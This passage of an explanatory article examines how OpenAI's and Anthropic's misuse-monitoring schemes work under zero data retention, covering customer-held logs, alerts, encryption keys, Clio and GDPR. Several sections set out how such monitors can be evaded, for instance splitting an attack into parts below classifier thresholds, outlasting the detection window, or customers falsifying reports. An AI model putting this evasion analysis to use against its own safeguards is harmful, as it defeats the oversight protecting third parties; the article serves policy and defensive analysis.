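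The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

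That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to attack anyone. But its announcement mentions thefts of business customers' credentials, and a thief using a bank's credentials would also have been covered by the bank's ZDR.

OpenAI began phasing in PSP on 22 September. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November.

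### How the new systems work

Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, explains PSP from OpenAI's implementation guide. For a customer with ZDR, the system works roughly like this:

1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
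3. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy of the record.
4. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for signs of misuse.
5. If they find any, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

Two safeguards limit OpenAI staff's access to the text. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. The software that reads the text also sends only a very short message back to OpenAI.

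The selection in the first step limits how much private text the system stores, but it also limits what the system can detect. Suppose an attacker divides a task into five parts, none of which triggers the classifier, and the sampling policy keeps one ordinary exchange in ten. The system needs at least two of the parts to see any connection between them. The chance that it stores two or more is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08

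or about 8%. If the policy kept half of all exchanges, the chance would be about 81%, but the customer would also be storing five times as many harmless conversations. The index may make up for some of the missing text, depending on what OpenAI records in it.

EFS seems to store more. Its automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team looks up the conversations in its own storage, investigates, and reports back to Anthropic.

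Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted in September that Anthropic had not stated the length of the window. The length matters because a monitor loses the early stages of any attack that lasts longer than the window. In one case, criminals used a company's stolen API key for three weeks. A 30-day window would have covered the whole attack, but a one-week window would have held at most a third of it at any one time.

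The table compares four designs. Some details depend on which options a customer chooses.

| | No retention | Provider retention | Customer-held storage | Provider storage under customer keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Ordinary ZDR | Anthropic's 30-day rule | PSP with ZDR; EFS | An option OpenAI was developing in August |
| Who holds the text | Nobody, once the model has answered | The provider or its cloud partner | The customer | The provider, in encrypted form |
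| Who holds the keys | Not applicable | The provider, unless the customer opts to manage them | The customer, if it opts to manage them | The customer |
| What software reads | Each request or conversation as it arrives | Up to 30 days of requests together | PSP: flagged and sampled exchanges. EFS: a rolling window of traffic | Stored exchanges |
| What the provider's staff see | Classifier results | Flagged conversations | PSP: category and severity. EFS: no conversation text | Category and severity |
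| Who receives the alert | The provider | The provider | The customer; with PSP, OpenAI gets a short version | The customer; OpenAI gets a short version |
| What remains detectable | Attacks visible in one conversation, and repeated high scores | Patterns across sessions and accounts | Patterns within one customer's stored traffic | The same, while the customer keeps the key available |

Customer-held storage probably makes it harder to detect an attack that involves several customers. Each customer's records are stored separately, and its security team can read only that customer's records. With PSP, OpenAI can notice that six customers had alerts of the same category in one week, but it would have to ask all six for the text to find out whether the same person was responsible. EFS also divides the work among companies. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud,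 the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

### Whether retention is really zero

Under ZDR with customer-held storage, the customer keeps a copy of the conversations and the supplier keeps none. Before the launch of EFS, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that where a mandatory copy is stored is a separate question from whether one exists. Convective notes that many compliance teams would not expect "zero retention" to leave them with 30 days of encrypted conversations to look after.

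The difference may not matter much to a bank, which already stores far more sensitive records and objected to having another company hold its data. But it matters a great deal to a lawyer who wanted some conversations to leave no trace, because a hacker could steal the new copy from the customer's storage, or a court could order the customer to produce it. "Zero provider retention" would be a fairer name, since the customer still has a copy.

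The new arrangement may also protect the company's secrets better than its employees' secrets. Under provider retention, the provider stores an employee's conversations, and its staff normally can't read them. With EFS, the employer stores them and decides who has access. Many companies already monitor their staff's computers, but an employee who asked a chatbot at work about a medical problem might prefer that an outside company held the log.

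The customer also has to investigate the alerts and sort real attacks from false alarms. As Help Net Security puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but cloud companies charge for storing and reading the data. A large bank already has people trained to investigate alerts and cleared to see confidential material, which is why the banks wanted the job. A small company that meets the eligibility rules might have nobody to read the alerts.

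Keeping conversations private from the provider also weakens protection for everyone else. Rapid updates to a safeguard depend on examples of the latest attacks, and Anthropic does not use text from EFS to train its models or classifiers. If Daniel tries a new kind of jailbreak through an EFS customer's account, the customer may catch him without Anthropic seeing the wording that worked. OpenAI lets customers share relevant text to support an investigation. A provider that wants to keep improving its classifiers will need many customers to share text voluntarily, and a company that has just suffered a break-in may be reluctant.

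### When the customer is the attacker

Alerting the customer makes sense if the attacker is a thief with a stolen key or an employee misusing the customer's account. The customer is a victim in both cases, and can cancel the key or speak to the employee faster than the provider could. But if the customer is running the attack, the alert reveals that the provider has detected it.

With EFS, Anthropic relies on the customer's security team to read the transcripts and report what it finds. A dishonest team could report that everything was fine, and Anthropic has no routine way to check because its staff don't see the conversations. An honest team could also miss a malicious insider among its own members. Anthropic would still have weaker evidence, such as results from the classifiers that screen individual requests, and could ask for an explanation if the reports seemed implausible.

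OpenAI is in a somewhat better position because it gets the category and severity of each alert directly. It can suspend a customer that repeatedly triggers serious alerts about cyberattacks without relying on the customer's own account. But it can't tell from category and severity alone whether the customer is an attacker or a security company whose staff study malware every day. It would have to either suspend a possibly innocent customer on weak evidence or ask a possible attacker for better evidence.

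Both companies reduce the problem by offering these systems only to eligible organisations, since a criminal would find it harder to pose as an approved business than to open an ordinary account. This restriction helps less when a real company resells access, or when its customers misuse the tools it builds on the model. That company may then receive an alert about a person it knows only by an email address.

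OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers in two ways. Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", it can declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer and keep that customer's text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff still can't review the text unless the law requires it. OpenAI may use "Safety Retention" if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

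In both cases, OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to an honest company, which may need to move confidential work elsewhere, but it also gives a guilty one time to stop. OpenAI can start keeping records only after giving notice, so it can't read what the customer sent earlier unless the customer still has the text and agrees to share it. Safety Retention is therefore more useful for limiting further misuse than for finding out what has already happened.

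### Who can check the limits on access

A customer has to take much of this on trust. The technical detail was not yet public when The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* appeared in August. OpenAI has since published a white paper and an implementation guide, so customers can examine the design, but they can't confirm from these documents that the software on OpenAI's servers follows it. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and thinks verification is the hard part.

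Customer-managed keys give customers some control. The instructions for a separate OpenAI product show how these keys usually work. The customer keeps the key in its own key service and gives OpenAI permission to ask the service to encrypt and decrypt data. Somebody who stole the stored files could not read them without that permission. The customer can also log every request to the service and withdraw the permission at any time.

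But while the permission lasts, the provider's software can decrypt the text, and must do so to monitor it. The log records when this happened but not what the software did with the text afterwards. The model also has to process every prompt unencrypted to answer it. Keys can therefore protect stored conversations from outsiders and from staff who lack access to the software, but the customer still needs some assurance about what the software does with the text.

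In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, discusses technologies that could provide privacy, including confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a program runs in a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrators can't look into. Remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running there. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anybody alters the program, and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The customer's key service releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches an approved version.

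Someone still has to read the approved program and confirm that it sends out only a category and a severity. Most customers would leave this to an independent auditor. They would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions remote attestation.

Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, and they are especially difficult for active defence. A provider that retrains its monitor within a day of seeing a new jailbreak produces a program with a new fingerprint each time. If an auditor needs a week to approve each version, the customers with the strongest privacy guarantees will always have older safeguards than other customers. The auditor could instead approve the surrounding program once and let the provider replace only the classifier inside it. The auditor would then have to make sure that even a badly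 designed classifier could not leak text through its output. A program that can output only one of ten categories and one of four severities has 40 possible messages, so each alert could reveal at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, roughly one letter of text.

Appeals and incidents, also on Tetali's list, are difficult for a different reason. If PSP wrongly flags a customer, the provider's staff can't read the conversation to correct the mistake. The customer can get a proper review only by handing over the text the system was supposed to protect.

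### Consumer conversations and Clio

Consumers get none of these options. OpenAI's ZDR controls don't cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic's 30-day rule changed nothing for consumers because the company already kept their conversations. People often discuss their health, relationships and finances with a chatbot, so their conversations may be at least as sensitive as a company's. Consumers have less protection mainly because a single subscriber can't negotiate the way a group of banks can.

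People other than the provider's employees may also see the text. According to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, contractors help it review flagged content, and their platform keeps samples only during the review.

Courts can also demand stored conversations, and they can override a provider's promise to delete text after 30 days. In 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order lasted several months and didn't cover business customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

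A provider that keeps consumers' conversations can limit how many of them its staff read. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose and introduced it in December 2024. Clio groups conversations and uses a language model to summarise them, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio also discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information before analysts see them.

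In one case, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to improve websites' search rankings. None of the conversations looked like a violation on its own, but together they showed coordinated abuse. Clio protects privacy better than having staff browse random chats, although this depends on the models following their instructions. It doesn't reduce retention, because it needs the original conversations. Analysts also have to link a suspicious group to particular accounts before they can suspend anyone, which removes the anonymity that the summary gave the people in that group.

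Others have used or extended the same approach. Since February 2025 Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work, has relied on Clio to match conversations to occupational tasks. Researchers at Google proposed a related system, Urania, in 2025 that replaces instructions to a model with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

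P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′)

where D and D′ are two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and P is the probability that the system produces a given result. The number ε controls the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing your conversation can change the probability of any published summary by a factor of at most about 1.11, so the summaries reveal very little about whether you were in the data.

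The same guarantee makes such a system poor at finding a lone attacker. One conversation about ransomware can barely change the result, so the result reveals almost nothing about it. A jailbreak search of 660,000 queries might still be visible, because the guarantee is weaker for a large group of conversations than for a single one. Differential privacy therefore suits research into how people use a model, and perhaps the discovery of large campaigns, but a provider needs a different system to catch somebody like Daniel.

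### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to conversations that contain information about identifiable people. It allows a provider to keep them for security, but requires a specific and legitimate purpose, limits the data to what is necessary for that purpose, and permits storage in identifiable form for "no longer than is necessary". Health information and some other sensitive data have extra protection, which would cover the patients' names in Priya's files.

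A provider's purpose for keeping conversations restricts what it can do with them later. A company that keeps them to detect attacks, for example, can't freely reuse them for advertising. But "safety" is a broad purpose that could cover anything from biological weapons to rude jokes. Customers are better protected if the provider lists the kinds of misuse it looks for, as Anthropic partly does for EFS.

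The provider also needs a legal basis for the processing, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its reasons against the rights of the people concerned. The GDPR's introductory text gives network and information security as an example of such an interest. That fits the use of a stolen API key, but someone who asks a chatbot for ransomware to use against a clinic isn't attacking the provider's network. In that case, the provider would have to rely on a broader interest in preventing crime, which seems reasonable but is a less direct argument. US cybersecurity law has a similar gap for people who only break a service's terms.

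A provider's duties under the GDPR also depend on who decides on the monitoring. A controller determines why and how to process personal data, while a processor acts on the controller's instructions. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) makes OpenAI a processor for its business customers and lists abuse and safety monitoring as part of the service it provides on their behalf. A provider that insists on keeping data against its customers' wishes, to protect third parties, looks more like a controller for that part of the work. The provider itself would then have to justify the monitoring and answer directly to the people whose data it holds.

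Customer-held storage makes these roles clearer, because the customer keeps the records and controls access to them. The customer still has to tell its employees about the monitoring and handle their requests to see their data, and some European countries have further rules on monitoring staff. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told CBINEWS that systems like PSP might help companies comply with the GDPR, depending on the details of each system.

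The law sets no number of days, so a provider has to justify its own. Anthropic has argued that it needs to keep data "for a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security pointed out that it had not explained why that period should be 30 days. A provider could test the figure by checking how many past attacks it would have detected with shorter records. If 14 days of records would have revealed 95 of 100 known campaigns and 30 days would have revealed 98, keeping everybody's conversations for the extra 16 days would have caught three more campaigns. That might be worthwhile if the campaigns involved biological weapons, but it would be hard to defend if they involved spam.

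PSP and EFS may eventually affect this argument for consumers too. If automated systems can detect the same attacks without the provider's staff reading the text, providers will find it harder to claim that staff access is necessary. Neither company has published figures comparing how many attacks its new system catches with how many it would catch under ordinary retention, so regulators can't yet judge how strong that argument is.
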